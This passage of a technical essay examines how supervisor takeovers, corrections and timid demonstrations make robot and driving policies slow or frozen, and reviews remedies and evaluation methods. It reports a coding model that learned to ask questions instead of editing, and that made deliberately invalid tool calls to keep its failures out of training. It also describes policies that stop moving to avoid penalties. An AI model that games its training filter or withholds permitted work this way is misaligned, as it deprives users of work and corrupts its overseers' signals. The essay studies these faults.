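The cart therefore creeps over a very wide range of penalties, and a team that only checks whether it still gets through the gap won't notice a problem until λ is near 800. A team could also cross the lower threshold by accident, because a takeover could easily take 30 seconds of a supervisor's time and the team might reasonably set λ to match. Creeping is then the best choice under the penalty for as long as this supervisor is watching. After the supervisor leaves, driving fast would take up nobody's attention, but the policy still creeps.

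How training counts time can lower the threshold further. The figure of 15 assumes that every fast pass takes 12 seconds. In the log, the supervisor turns 60% of fast attempts into slow passes, so an attempt takes 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 20.2 = 16.9 seconds on average. If training counts that time against the policy, the cart switches to slow passes at a λ of about 6.

The result also depends on what the supervisor does when the cart stalls. If the supervisor takes over more than 5% of the time when it stalls, as the impatient supervisors in the robot-arm experiments might, the policy prefers passing slowly to standing still, even when avoiding the penalty is its only objective. It still prefers slow passing to fast passing, because slow passing draws a takeover 5% of the time and fast passing 60%.

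Training can penalize takeovers even when nobody has set a penalty. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander with a takeover reward of zero but recorded each takeover as the end of the episode. The policy still learned to avoid takeovers, because ending the episode cut off later rewards, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend recording a takeover as an interruption, so that training still counts the estimated value of the situation in which it happened. If training minimizes a total number of seconds, as it does for the cart, the same mistake has the opposite effect. Ending the episode avoids the remaining seconds, so the policy with the best score provokes a takeover as soon as possible.

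### Policies that stopped moving

In two driving experiments, the trained car stayed still. Li and colleagues' method, HACO, uses no task reward. It raises the estimated value of the human's actions during takeovers, lowers that of the actions the human overrode, and penalizes the car at the first step of each takeover. Without this penalty, the car relied on being rescued and drove straight for the edge of the road, because a takeover led to the highly valued human actions.

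The size of the cost normally depends on how much the car's action differed from the human's:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions).

When Li and colleagues replaced this formula with a constant penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point and never reached a destination. A car trained with the full method reached 83% of its destinations. The stationary car looked safer, with 0.42 collisions per test drive against 0.79 for the full method. The human expert averaged 0.16 collisions and finished 98% of the drives.

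*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) built on HACO and repeated the test with the same outcome. With a constant cost, the car stayed at its starting point and had a success rate of 2%, against 85% for the full method. A car that never moved should have had a success rate of zero, so either a few test drives differed or the description is slightly too strong.

Both teams suspect bad timing rather than an overcautious supervisor. People react late, so the penalty may fall on an action that was already getting the car out of danger. A constant penalty applies in full to that action, while the angle formula gives only a small penalty if the car was already doing roughly what the human then did.

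A later simulation makes this explanation plausible. Pronovost and colleagues delayed the takeovers of a simulated supervisor that had no aversion to risk. Under RLIF, the success rate fell from 62% with no delay to 1% with a delay of 32 steps, so mistimed takeovers can ruin a policy even when the supervisor is not risk-averse.

The two driving teams each ran the constant-penalty test only once and didn't establish which takeovers were needed. Their results show that a constant penalty can freeze a car, even when training also pulls it towards the human's actions. They don't show that risk aversion caused the freezing, but it could have the same effect, because late takeovers and nervous ones both penalize harmless driving, and a car that stays at its starting point avoids all the penalties.

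The angle formula doesn't remove a supervisor's caution either. Suppose an action consists of a steering value and a throttle value, with negative throttle for braking. If the car accelerates hard and the human takes over to accelerate gently in the same direction, the angle is zero and so is the cost. If a nervous supervisor brakes instead, even lightly, the angle is 180 degrees and the cost is 2, twice the constant cost.

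In the experiment with the lander that never came down, Pronovost and colleagues recorded an expert policy's flights, identified combinations of speed and height that the expert never used, and made the simulated supervisor stop the lander whenever it reached one of them. A good landing therefore caused no takeovers. Policies trained with RLIF still stayed away from the ground, in different ways across training runs. In a running task where the supervisor compared the values of actions, an RLIF policy bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

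Software agents can hold back in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model on the responses of real users. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen sharply, and changed the reward.

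These signals were user feedback rather than takeovers, but the incentive is the same. If an accepted edit scores 1, a rejected edit scores −L and a question scores 0, the model does better to ask whenever the chance of rejection exceeds 1/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 10% when L = 9. Some of those questions would be useful, and Jackson and colleagues wanted the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but under their reward the incentive to ask never reversed, however few edits were left.

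They also found that the model exploited a filter on its training data. Their system originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of training. A robotics team that drops aborted or incomplete runs from its log could create the same incentive.

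### Training a blocker

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier called the Blocker on about four and a half hours of a person stopping a game-playing agent from reaching a forbidden outcome. The Blocker scored each proposed action, and the system blocked every action that scored above a threshold. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action but, unlike agents trained with RLIF, it still received the ordinary reward for playing well.

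The team cared most about never missing a catastrophe, so it accepted false alarms, in which harmless actions were blocked. The team describes starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This procedure removes the false alarms that make learning impossible, but it can leave those that only slow learning or force the agent to take detours.

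For the cart, the threshold has much the same effect as λ. If the classifier learns the supervisor's rates correctly, a threshold above 60% permits fast passes, one between 5% and 60% permits only slow passes, and one below 5% permits only standing still. In two of the three games, however, the classifier's score can differ from the true chance of a block, because training gave blocked and unblocked actions equal total weight. If the supervisor blocks 1% of all actions, this weighting gives an action with a true 1% chance of being blocked a score of 50%.

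False alarms spread because a classifier also scores situations the supervisor never judged. Suppose the supervisor stopped 60 of 100 fast passes with 20 centimetres of clearance and 2 of 100 with a full metre, and nobody tried anything in between. A standard logistic model, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the takeover rate, predicts 15% at 60 centimetres. With a threshold of 10%, it blocks every fast pass with less than about 68 centimetres of clearance, though the supervisor might have accepted 40. Lowering the threshold for safety extends the ban to more situations where nobody has seen a problem.

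Saunders and colleagues didn't measure this kind of spread, and it could do little harm in their simplest games. In Pong, the agent was forbidden to move its paddle into a strip at the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every attempt, and the agent still mastered the game. The same classifier worked equally well on several other agents. This reuse is convenient, but it can also pass one supervisor's caution on to every agent the classifier is used with.

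Checking the labels helped in a harder game, Road Runner. After an early classifier failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They could recognise mistakes because they had defined the forbidden outcome in advance. A risk-averse supervisor who reviewed the warehouse log would probably confirm all 60 takeovers, because each was what the supervisor wanted to do.

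### Too much permitted, or the best policy forbidden

Pronovost and colleagues give a geometric account of what avoiding takeovers can and can't teach. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × P(situation s and action a at step t).

If policies can choose at random, the set of all possible d is convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. The set has flat sides and corners. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor takes over after action a in situation s. A policy's takeover rate is then the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all situations and actions. This sum is linear in d, so it reaches its minimum on a face of the set, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. All policies on that face avoid takeovers equally well, however much they differ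 at the task.

The face contains only the best policy if the supervisor takes over at any departure from the single best action, and nearly every policy if the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one situation. Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative when the policies on the face differ little in task value. They prove that no fixed way of choosing among these policies is right for every task if there are at least two. In the limit, RLIF picks the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers, which explains why the lander's behaviour varied so much between runs.

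The caution also spreads to earlier decisions. An action that never draws a takeover can still be ruled out if it leads to a situation where every action risks one. If the supervisor sometimes stops the cart in the narrow aisle no matter what the cart does there, then turning into the aisle is ruled out, and the cart takes a detour or stays at the depot.

The analysis distinguishes two faults that can each leave a machine standing still. In the first, the takeovers rule out too little. Suppose the supervisor stops only fast passes in the earlier case, where a scrape adds 2,000 seconds and going slowly is best. Neither the slow pass nor standing still draws a takeover, although standing still loses 60 seconds and the slow pass loses only 22. The takeovers are correct but incomplete, as they were for the lander that avoided the ground. Any reasonable information about the task, such as how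 much delay matters or a prior policy that usually gets through, is enough to choose the slow pass.

In the other case, the takeovers rule out the best policy. With the original scrape cost of 200 seconds and takeover rates of 60%, 5% and 0%, the minimal face is a single point, standing still. These takeovers therefore count as perfectly informative, yet the resulting policy is 48 seconds per pass worse than the best one. Pronovost and colleagues prove that every policy on a narrow face is close to optimal, but they compare it only with other policies on the same face, so the proof doesn't show whether the supervisor has excluded a better one.

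A tie-breaker doesn't help in this second case, because there is no tie. If the supervisor never stopped slow passes, a tie-breaker based on task costs would get the cart moving, but only slowly. The policy recovers the fast pass only if the task costs outweigh the takeovers, which for this supervisor requires a λ below 15. But if some takeovers protect against a harm that the task costs leave out, such as frightening a worker on foot, a small λ gives that harm little weight too.

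Pronovost and colleagues also ran a version of the lander experiment with this second fault, in which the simulated supervisor intervened at descent speeds that the expert itself used. RLIF policies again stayed away from the ground. RIFT, a variant that also keeps the policy close to a prior policy, landed more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. The researchers present RIFT's result as a success, and by their measure it is, because the lander lands. It is also the clearest simulated case of a supervisor's needless interventions making a policy slower at its task.

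### Random and systematic errors

Unneeded takeovers do less lasting harm if they happen at random. Suppose a distracted supervisor interrupts 10% of all attempts, whatever the cart is doing, in addition to the usual takeovers. The takeover rates rise from 60%, 5% and 0% to 64%, 14.5% and 10%. Their order stays the same and the differences shrink by a tenth, so the cart would turn slow at a λ of 16.6 instead of 14.9. The proof by Luo and colleagues still holds with false alarms for the same reason, since their supervisor wrongly interrupts every acceptable action with the same probability, 1 − β.

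Random interruptions mostly increase the amount of data needed. At an interruption rate of 30%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points with 100 passes of each kind, and 0.65 with 10,000. Each interruption can also hide the rest of the run. Pronovost and colleagues added random stops to the lander's training until 80% of otherwise successful flights would have had one. The success rate under RLIF fell from 66% to 47%, but it was 67% when the share rose to 90%, so the variation between training runs was larger than any clear trend.

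Random interruptions can even encourage haste. If the chance of an interruption is a constant 1% per second, about 10% of ten-second passes and 18% of twenty-second ones are interrupted, so an undiscounted penalty favours getting through quickly.

More data doesn't remove a systematic error. After 10,000 fast passes, the estimated takeover rate is still 60%, only with less uncertainty. Luo and colleagues give some indirect evidence on how systematic and random errors compare. In their simulated walking task, the supervisor judged actions by a poor value estimate learned from a weak walker's data. For two of the three supervisors, the trained policy scored lower than with takeovers at random moments (79 against 107, and 39 against 76). For the supervisor who walked worst, it scored higher (34 against 19). The scores varied enormously between runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

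### Why a timid policy stays timid

A policy that is too bold keeps triggering takeovers, which provide the evidence to correct it, but a policy that is too timid produces no such evidence. Once the cart drives slowly through every gap, the log gains no more fast passes, and even a thousand slow passes without a takeover don't show what the supervisor would do if the cart went faster.

Suppose the supervisor has come to trust the cart over a few months and would now stop only 10% of fast passes. With λ = 20, a fast pass would count as 12 + 2 = 14 seconds and a slow one as 21.2, so the cart should speed up. But its training data still include the 100 old fast passes with their 60 takeovers, and at that takeover rate a fast pass counts as 24 seconds. Going fast looks better only once the average takeover rate in the data falls below 46%, which takes 39 new fast passes. If the cart passes the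 gap 40 times a day and tries going fast 1% of the time, it needs about 97 days.

In the original log, the supervisor let only 40 of the first 100 fast passes run to the end, and those were probably the ones that looked easiest. At a scrape rate of 1%, 40 passes would most likely produce no scrapes, which is too little evidence to show whether the supervisor was right.

A permanent blocker keeps the agent from discovering, even by accident, that a forbidden action is safe. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that the agent never quite stopped attempting forbidden moves because it kept forgetting the old penalties. At times the probability of such a move rose as high as 30%. This kind of forgetting would help a cart that has learned to creep needlessly if the cart could then complete a fast pass successfully. But the classifier blocks the attempt and issues another penalty, so the cart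 learns again to avoid the fast pass.

Imitation has the same problem even though it uses no penalty. A nervous supervisor has no reason to take over from a slow policy, so they add no new corrections, and the old slow ones stay in the training set. Only a supervisor who objects to slowness counteracts this, and the log won't record their objections if it misses presses of the accelerator.

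## Slow movement copied from careful operators

The supervisor who crept through the gap wanted the cart to go slowly. Many operators are slow unintentionally, but a policy that imitates them still copies their pace because of how robots record movement.

Most recordings store positions at fixed time intervals, and the policy learns to predict the next positions. If an operator takes three seconds to move a gripper 30 centimetres and the robot records ten positions a second, each position lies one centimetre beyond the last. A policy that predicts these positions perfectly also takes three seconds. Nothing in the data indicates that the policy should copy the route but not the speed. Teaching the same route at twice the speed would mean changing every position the policy is trained to predict, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PathTime-VLA*.

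Policies can copy pauses too. If the supervisor stops the cart at the gap and needs two seconds to pick up the joystick, the log contains 20 steps in which the cart stays at the entrance and one in which it sets off. A policy whose only input is the current position, and which picks at random among the actions recorded there, sets off with probability 1/21 at each step. It waits 20 steps on average, the same two seconds, but about one time in 20 it waits six seconds or more.

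### Caution, controls and pauses

An operator can be slow because they are cautious, because the remote controls make fast movement difficult, or because they pause to think or take hold of the controls. Only the first cause reflects the operator's attitude to risk, and a recording usually mixes all three.

*ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a two-armed robot. In puppeteering, the operator moves a second pair of arms and the robot copies them. In direct handling, the operator holds handles on the robot's grippers and moves its arms while the motors cancel their weight. Seven volunteers with little or no experience practised on both for three minutes and watched an expert. They then tried ten times to insert a battery into a remote control as quickly as possible. Task times differed by more than 50% between the two methods for both new and experienced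 operators, and direct handling was up to three times as fast.

The volunteers did the same task on both interfaces and were told to hurry on both, so a fixed attitude to risk can't explain the gap. Caution may still contribute, because delays and poor feedback can make anyone move carefully. But better controls would remove that kind of caution, and it shouldn't count as evidence of how much the operator minds a mistake.

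The difference also appeared in the trained policies. One trained on puppeteering took 17.9 seconds to insert the battery and succeeded in 55% of attempts, while one trained on direct handling took 5.7 seconds and succeeded in 85%. This comparison is less controlled than the user study because operators recorded the direct-handling demonstrations against a timer.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate how fast people carrying a handheld gripper would follow the paths that remote operators recorded. The estimated handheld pace was typically 1.28 times as fast as the remote operators' in open space and 1.57 times as fast near a grasp or release. This suggests that remote control slows operators most where a robot also has the best reason to be slow, which makes it hard to separate the slowness caused by remote control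 from the slowness the task needs.

### Speeding up everything, or keeping only the fastest

The simplest remedy is to run the slow policy faster, but this lowered success in tests by Yao and colleagues, especially on a task that needed precision. When they doubled the rate at which the puppeteering policy sent its commands, success with the battery fell from 55% to 15%. When they skipped every second action instead, it fell to 30%, and the arm sometimes hovered over the battery without pushing it in. Clearing a table needs less precision, and either method lowered success only from 90% to 85%.

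Another approach is to train only on the fastest recordings, but this produced little or no speedup in tests by Moon and colleagues. They selected the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 episodes from DROID, a large public collection of remote-controlled demonstrations. These episodes moved at 1.5 times the usual pace, but the resulting policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the episodes. They also trained a policy to stack cups on a real robot, using only the shortest quarter of the recordings. It succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, and its successful attempts took longer than those of a policy trained on all the recordings.

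One possible reason is that an episode can be fast because it contains long movements through open space, from which a policy learns nothing about grasping faster. Discarding most of the data also leaves fewer examples of awkward situations. A team that keeps only its boldest supervisor's corrections could run into both problems, and it would start with much less data.

### Deciding where slowness is needed

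Moon and colleagues had more success when they learned the pace from the fast recordings and applied it to the routes in every recording. Their model uses the shape of a 32-centimetre stretch of path, images from a wrist camera, and the task instruction to predict a range of speeds at which the faster group would cover each two centimetres. The researchers replace the recorded timing with the median prediction, which removes the pauses, and retrain the policy. For the cup-stacking task, the faster group was the same shortest quarter of recordings that had failed as training data by itself. With its pace applied to every recording, the robot stacked the cups in 29 of 30 attempts.

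The retimed robot slows down where the faster group slows down, so it keeps any caution that group shares. It can't learn a pace that nobody has demonstrated. Some failures at speed come from the controller rather than the policy. A policy trained at the recorded pace folded a towel in 4 of 30 attempts with a standard controller, and in 29 of 30 with a controller that plans within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and torque.

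*EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) takes the pace from videos of people doing the task by hand. It divides the videos and the robot recordings into phases, such as approach, grasp and release, and speeds up each robot phase by the ratio of its length to the human's, counted in frames. Since the videos have about 20 frames a second and the robot recordings about 10, the retimed recordings run at roughly half the human pace. For straightening a rope, the method sped up the approach about sixfold and left the release unchanged. For moving a block with a tower stacked on it, the factors ran from about 2.1 down to 1.2. The estimates need a fair number of videos, and success fell by 22.5 percentage points with 5 instead of 40.

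*VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to watch each recording and mark the parts that need care. It then drops frames from the other parts, so a policy trained on the result moves faster there. In three of the five tasks, it also doubled the speed of the careful parts and quadrupled the rest. The policies ran about 2.13 times as fast on average, and up to 2.57 times as fast.

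The best illustration is a robot carrying a tower of loose blocks. An older method, SAIL, treats simple movements as safe to speed up, including carrying a tower in a straight line. Another, DemoSpeedup, speeds up the parts where the predictions of a policy trained on the demonstrations are least certain, and it kept switching between fast and slow. Both methods knocked the tower over. The AI model identified the risk that the blocks could fall and kept the whole transfer slow.

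This relies on the model's judgement, rather than the operator's, about where to be careful. In a plug-insertion task, a smaller model marked fewer parts as needing care, and the success rate was 47%, compared with 63% for the larger model. Even with good marking, the robot's controller limits how fast it can move. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues raised the speed until the controller could no longer keep up, success fell by nearly 30% in both tasks they tried. The higher speed saved little time because the robot had to redo what it got wrong.

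Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, leave the recordings and the policy alone and change the speed at run time. A user requests a speed, and the software thins out the policy's planned movements and rescales those that remain. To decide how far to rescale, it computes 1 − cos(angle) for each pair of successive movements, which is 0 on a straight line and 1 at a right-angled turn. With I as the largest value in the plan, the scaling factor is

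f = f_c + (f_s − f_c) × e^(−λI).

Here f_s is the bold setting for the requested speed, f_c is the cautious setting, and λ sets how quickly the robot shifts from f_s to f_c as the plan turns more. The robot uses the bold setting when the plan is straight and stays close to the original step length when the plan has many turns.

This works because operators tend to hesitate at critical moments such as grasping, which leaves small turns in the recordings that the policy reproduces. But a nervous operator's needless hesitation leaves the same turns, so FreeSpeed would preserve it too. Conversely, the cart's slow pass is straight, so FreeSpeed would speed it up even where a scrape would be very costly.

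The table gives real-robot results, with times averaged over successful attempts. The last row shows speeds relative to the original policy, because it combines four tasks.

| Task and source of the pace | Original policy | Adjusted policy | A cruder alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups, faster demonstrators | 6.0 s, 97% success | 3.5 s, 97% | Fastest recordings only: 7.1 s, 30% |
| Rope, human videos | 14.8 s, 60% | 5.6 s, 80% | Everything 4× faster: 5.9 s, 55% |
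| Block tower, human videos | 14.5 s, 55% | 12.9 s, 85% | Everything 4× faster: 4.9 s, 25% |
| Plug, AI model's marking | 46.1 s, 53% | 19.3 s, 63% | AI model with a bare prompt: 18.9 s, 32% |
| Four tasks, run-time control at a 4× request | 1×, 94% | 1.75×, 91% | Plain skipping of actions: 2.18×, 11% |

Much of the recorded slowness was clearly unnecessary for success in these tasks, but the tests are too small to reveal rare accidents. If moving faster caused an accident in one of every 100 attempts, even a test of 60 attempts would have a 55% chance of recording none. A risk-averse supervisor worries about these rare accidents, and how many to accept is a separate decision.

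### Measurements on corrections

Nearly all of this evidence concerns full demonstrations. Corrections may well be slower, since they begin in a position the operator didn't choose, and in the simulated robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues they were less direct than demonstrations.

*PathTime-VLA* comes closest to measuring the cost of that slowness on a real robot. Huang and colleagues treat the timing of corrections as unreliable, because it may reflect network delays, the interface or the operator's habits. Their policy therefore predicts the route and the time for each stretch separately. It first learns both from demonstrations and corrections. The researchers then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to choose a speed for each short stretch of movement. If the options run from 0 (slowest) to B − 1 (fastest), choosing option b costs

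c × (1 − b/(B − 1)),

where c is a small constant. Success earns a larger reward at the end, and a failure or safety stop brings a penalty. The robot thus has a reason to go slowly only where speed makes it fail. If a nervous supervisor can trigger the safety stop, though, their caution returns through the penalty.

A last stage refines the routes using the outcomes of these runs. The finished policy succeeded in 58 of 60 total attempts at inserting a peg, opening a microwave and putting tape in a drawer, compared with 57 for the policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections, running at its learned pace. The finished policy's successful attempts were 39–52% shorter. That saving combines faster timing with better routes, and it doesn't show how much of the original slowness came from the corrections.

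Two other methods use reinforcement learning to speed up policies trained on demonstrations alone. *SpeedTuning* (2026) learns a speed multiplier and reaches more than 2.4 times the original speed. *SpeedAug* (2025) first trains a policy on recordings played at many speeds, then improves it through practice. In one test, 16 minutes of practice on a real robot raised the number of successes per minute. The practice seems to matter, because Oh and colleagues found that the first-stage policy succeeded 32.5% of the time without it, compared with 57.5% for the policy trained at the recorded pace.

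Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined corrections with reinforcement learning on a larger scale in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step before it finishes and a large penalty for failure. A second model learns to predict the time remaining. The researchers label each action according to whether it beat that prediction by a set margin, except that they label all corrections "positive". The policy trains on all the data with these labels, then runs with the label fixed to "positive". It therefore learns even slow corrections as examples of good behaviour, despite the time penalty.

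Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and write that even expert operators can't guarantee that stepping in will improve overall speed. Their results on folding T-shirts and shorts fit this view. Throughput (successful completions per hour) rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any corrections. The success rate had already passed 90% after the first round, so the second round's gain came mostly from speed.

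For assembling boxes, each round combined 600 unsupervised attempts with 360 that included corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. On varied laundry and espresso making, throughput more than doubled after the policy trained on its own attempts, and failures fell by about half, so some of the gains came from reliability rather than speed. In the 2026 version of the paper, Amin and colleagues also found that a laundry policy trained on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one trained on those plus the robot's unsupervised attempts.

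Separating route from pace suits corrections that show a robot arm where to go. At the warehouse gap, however, the supervisor changes only the cart's speed, so a method that discards timing discards the whole correction. Discarding it is an improvement if a scrape adds 200 seconds. If a scrape adds 2,000 seconds, the supervisor was right to slow down, and the policy would have to relearn the slow pass through reinforcement learning, from scrapes that happen about once in 100 fast passes.

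## Deciding how much caution is right and testing for excess

At the warehouse gap, creeping is right if a scrape adds 2,000 seconds but wasteful if it adds 200. A team can't get that figure, or the number of scrapes it should accept, from takeover logs. It has to settle both before it can show that a policy is too cautious, and it also has to decide whose unease counts.

### Which reasons for a takeover deserve weight

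The objective should account for passengers' discomfort. If hard braking feels as bad to them as two extra seconds of travel, the objective should penalize both equally, and a policy that brakes gently is then better at its task. This reasoning doesn't extend to an operator who flinches at a sharp turn while watching by video, because the operator doesn't feel the turn.

An operator's fear of blame doesn't justify extra caution in a cart that runs unsupervised. Avoiding a reprimand helps no one else in the warehouse, and without supervision there is no operator to reprimand.

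Caution about a harm that the reward omits may be correct, but it can look the same as fear of blame. In the earlier example, a supervisor who answered for both delays and scrapes took over if a reprimand felt worse than about 911 seconds of delay. Creeping becomes the better choice if each scrape causes damage that the reward omits, such as broken stock, and that damage is worse than 911 seconds of delay. The supervisor behaves the same way in both cases, but the objective should include the damage and not the reprimand.

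Once the team has confirmed that a supervisor was mistaken about what the cart had detected, it should disregard that belief when deciding how much caution is right. It should count a supervisor's habitual safety margin only if the extra distance prevents harm or people who work beside the cart value it.

### For and against keeping a supervisor's risk aversion

That leaves the supervisor who knows the odds, has accounted for every harm, and still prefers the slow pass. The best argument for keeping this preference is that it isn't a mistake. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue,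 and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Even if the chance of saving three were only 34%, the gamble would still be slightly better on average, and it would be very hard to fault anyone for refusing it. A machine that makes a choice in a person's place should share that person's attitude to risk, or at least let them set it.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on software that acts for its users, adds that some people find exposure to risk distressing in itself, so a bold machine harms them even when nothing goes wrong. It also cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that anyone deciding for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her rule would apply to most robots that work among strangers, since a pedestrian can't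 tell an approaching car how much risk is acceptable.

These arguments support using the risk attitude of the people who bear the risk, who are often not the supervisor. Clatterbuck and colleagues also find the case for copying a person's attitude most convincing when the machine represents that person, which an assistant does when it writes to others in their name but a warehouse cart does not.

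The case against keeping the supervisor's risk aversion starts from the fact that a supervisor thinks about one pass at a time, while a designer chooses for thousands at once. Thoma argues that from the designer's position each machine should be risk-neutral, because the combined result will almost certainly be better.

In the cart example, this takes effect within 20 passes. For a single pass, slow is better than fast, with a CVaR at 5% of 24 seconds against 50. For the total time of 20 passes, fast is slightly better, at 472 seconds against 480. For 10,000 passes, the CVaR is about 124,000 seconds for fast and 203,000 for slow. A supervisor who considered half a day's passes instead of only the next one would let the cart go fast, even if they were just as risk-averse.

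This argument works because the same warehouse bears all the delays, so good and bad passes offset each other, and because the calculation treats scrapes as independent. Neither condition always holds. The minutes that 10,000 passengers save don't compensate a pedestrian injured by a car, and a fault in shared software can cause many accidents at once. The argument is therefore much weaker for injuries, though it is strong for scraped shelves.

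### An explicit limit, or a style the user sets

A reasonable middle course is to write down a limit on harm, such as one scrape in 200 passes, and look for the policy with the highest task value within it. If scrapes vary a lot in severity, the team can limit CVaR instead. Supervisors should have a say in the limit, but by arguing for it openly, where others can disagree, instead of imposing it through hundreds of takeovers.

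Users can choose a style within that limit, as long as the consequences fall mainly on them. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a self-driving car shouldn't adopt the habits of an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Thoma points out that each owner may choose a selfish setting for their own car, although all of them would be happier if everyone chose a considerate one. So it makes sense to let passengers choose how gently a car brakes, but not how much danger it poses to cyclists.

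In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied whether matching a car's style to its driver's would reduce voluntary takeovers. The 48 participants followed another vehicle past roadworks in a driving simulator, once driving by hand and also with a conservative and an aggressive automated style. They earned a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes without speeding or crashing. Participants took over 34 times in 48 automated drives, 19 with the conservative style and 15 with the aggressive one. The difference is small, but the conservative style didn't stop people in a hurry from taking over.

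Zhong and colleagues model the driver's distrust as a running total. Every tenth of a second, it grows in proportion to

U = w₁ × difference in gap + w₂ × difference in speed + w₃ × expected lateness,

with some random noise. The differences compare the automated car with how the driver would have driven, and the weights add up to 1. When the total passes a personal threshold, the driver takes over. The researchers then trained a controller to keep U low and traffic smooth, with penalties for collisions and speeding. In 2,000 simulated drives, it caused over 12% fewer takeovers than the controller from the experiment and over 30% fewer than one fitted to real automated cars. Takeovers in the simulations also made the cars behind brake and accelerate more, so an unneeded takeover can cost people other than the driver.

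The simulated drivers were copies of the fitted model, which takes over when U has been high for long enough, so a controller trained to lower U was likely to do well with them. The researchers didn't test it on new people. Fewer takeovers also don't prove that a car drives with the right amount of caution, because it can satisfy a timid driver by driving just as timidly. It is best to match the driver's style only in choices that the limit on harm leaves open.

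### Running the policy without the supervisor

Once the team has an objective and a limit, it should run the policy without help, because the success rate with takeovers can be much higher than the policy achieves alone. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of which situations robots should practise, gives an example. A simulated robot arm had to put a square nut on a peg, and both could start anywhere in a wide area. As a comparison for their own method, the researchers trained the arm with HiL-SERL, an existing method that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. Late in training, the operator took over in 85–96% of episodes, and the success rate with this help reached 0.95. In the last test without help, it was 0.02, or one success in 50 attempts. The arm also succeeded in only one of the 436 training episodes in which the operator never took over.

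That was a single training run, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance variation in testing. The proposed method also did better with an operator's help. On three real tasks, the robot and operator together completed 98% of training episodes, while the final policies alone succeeded in 34–76% of tests.

Results from assisted runs can also make a policy look worse than it is. Ankile and colleagues point out that operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so some takeovers happen in episodes that would have succeeded without help. A team that counts every takeover as a failure may decide that its cart is unsafe and slow it down even more.

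Their test procedure avoids both problems. On two of the real tasks, they tested every policy from the same 50 new starting positions in each round, without interventions. They mixed the order and hid from the operator which policy was running. Hiding the policy seems especially useful in tests of caution, where a nervous tester might set up an easier scene for a policy known to be bold. Mixing the order also protects against changes in the lab. The researchers cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 after an unrelated change to the lab.

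A policy that could injure someone can't simply run alone. The team can test it in simulation, on a closed course or among padded shelves, or keep a person at the emergency stop with a written rule for when to press it. A run that ends in a stop shouldn't count as a success, even if the person then finishes the job.

### Task value and harm together

An evaluation needs both a harm rate and a completion rate, because a policy can avoid harm by doing nothing or complete more tasks by being reckless. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, report both. They retrained a simulated self-driving car on cases reconstructed from robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou, and checked whether it had become overcautious using scenes in which a pedestrian sped up only slightly or a neighbouring car moved a little within its lane. The car passed a test if it neither collided nor got stuck, so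 the stuck rate is 100% minus the pass and collision rates.

| How the car was retrained | Person crossing: collided / stuck / passed | Car cutting in: collided / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replay of the recordings | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Cause of the takeover chosen at random | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL, which tries to identify the cause | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

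Choosing the cause at random led to far fewer collisions than direct replay, but the car passed fewer tests because it got stuck so often. The DRARL car collided and got stuck less often than the random-choice car, so at least some of the latter's waiting was excess caution.

It is less clear whether the DRARL car is still too cautious. Zhou and colleagues write that their method prevents excessive conservatism, but the car got stuck in 18% of the crossing tests. A policy with no collisions and fewer stuck runs would show that some of this waiting was unnecessary, but none of the three policies met both conditions.

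Policies should be compared at equal harm rates. A team can run each policy at several speed caps, plot average time against scrape rate, and compare the times at the chosen scrape limit. For the cart, even a random mixture of fast and slow passes is a useful benchmark. Going fast on 44% of passes and slowly on the rest causes one scrape per 200 passes and takes 16.6 seconds on average. A trained policy that scrapes as often but takes 19 seconds wastes at least 2.4 seconds a pass.

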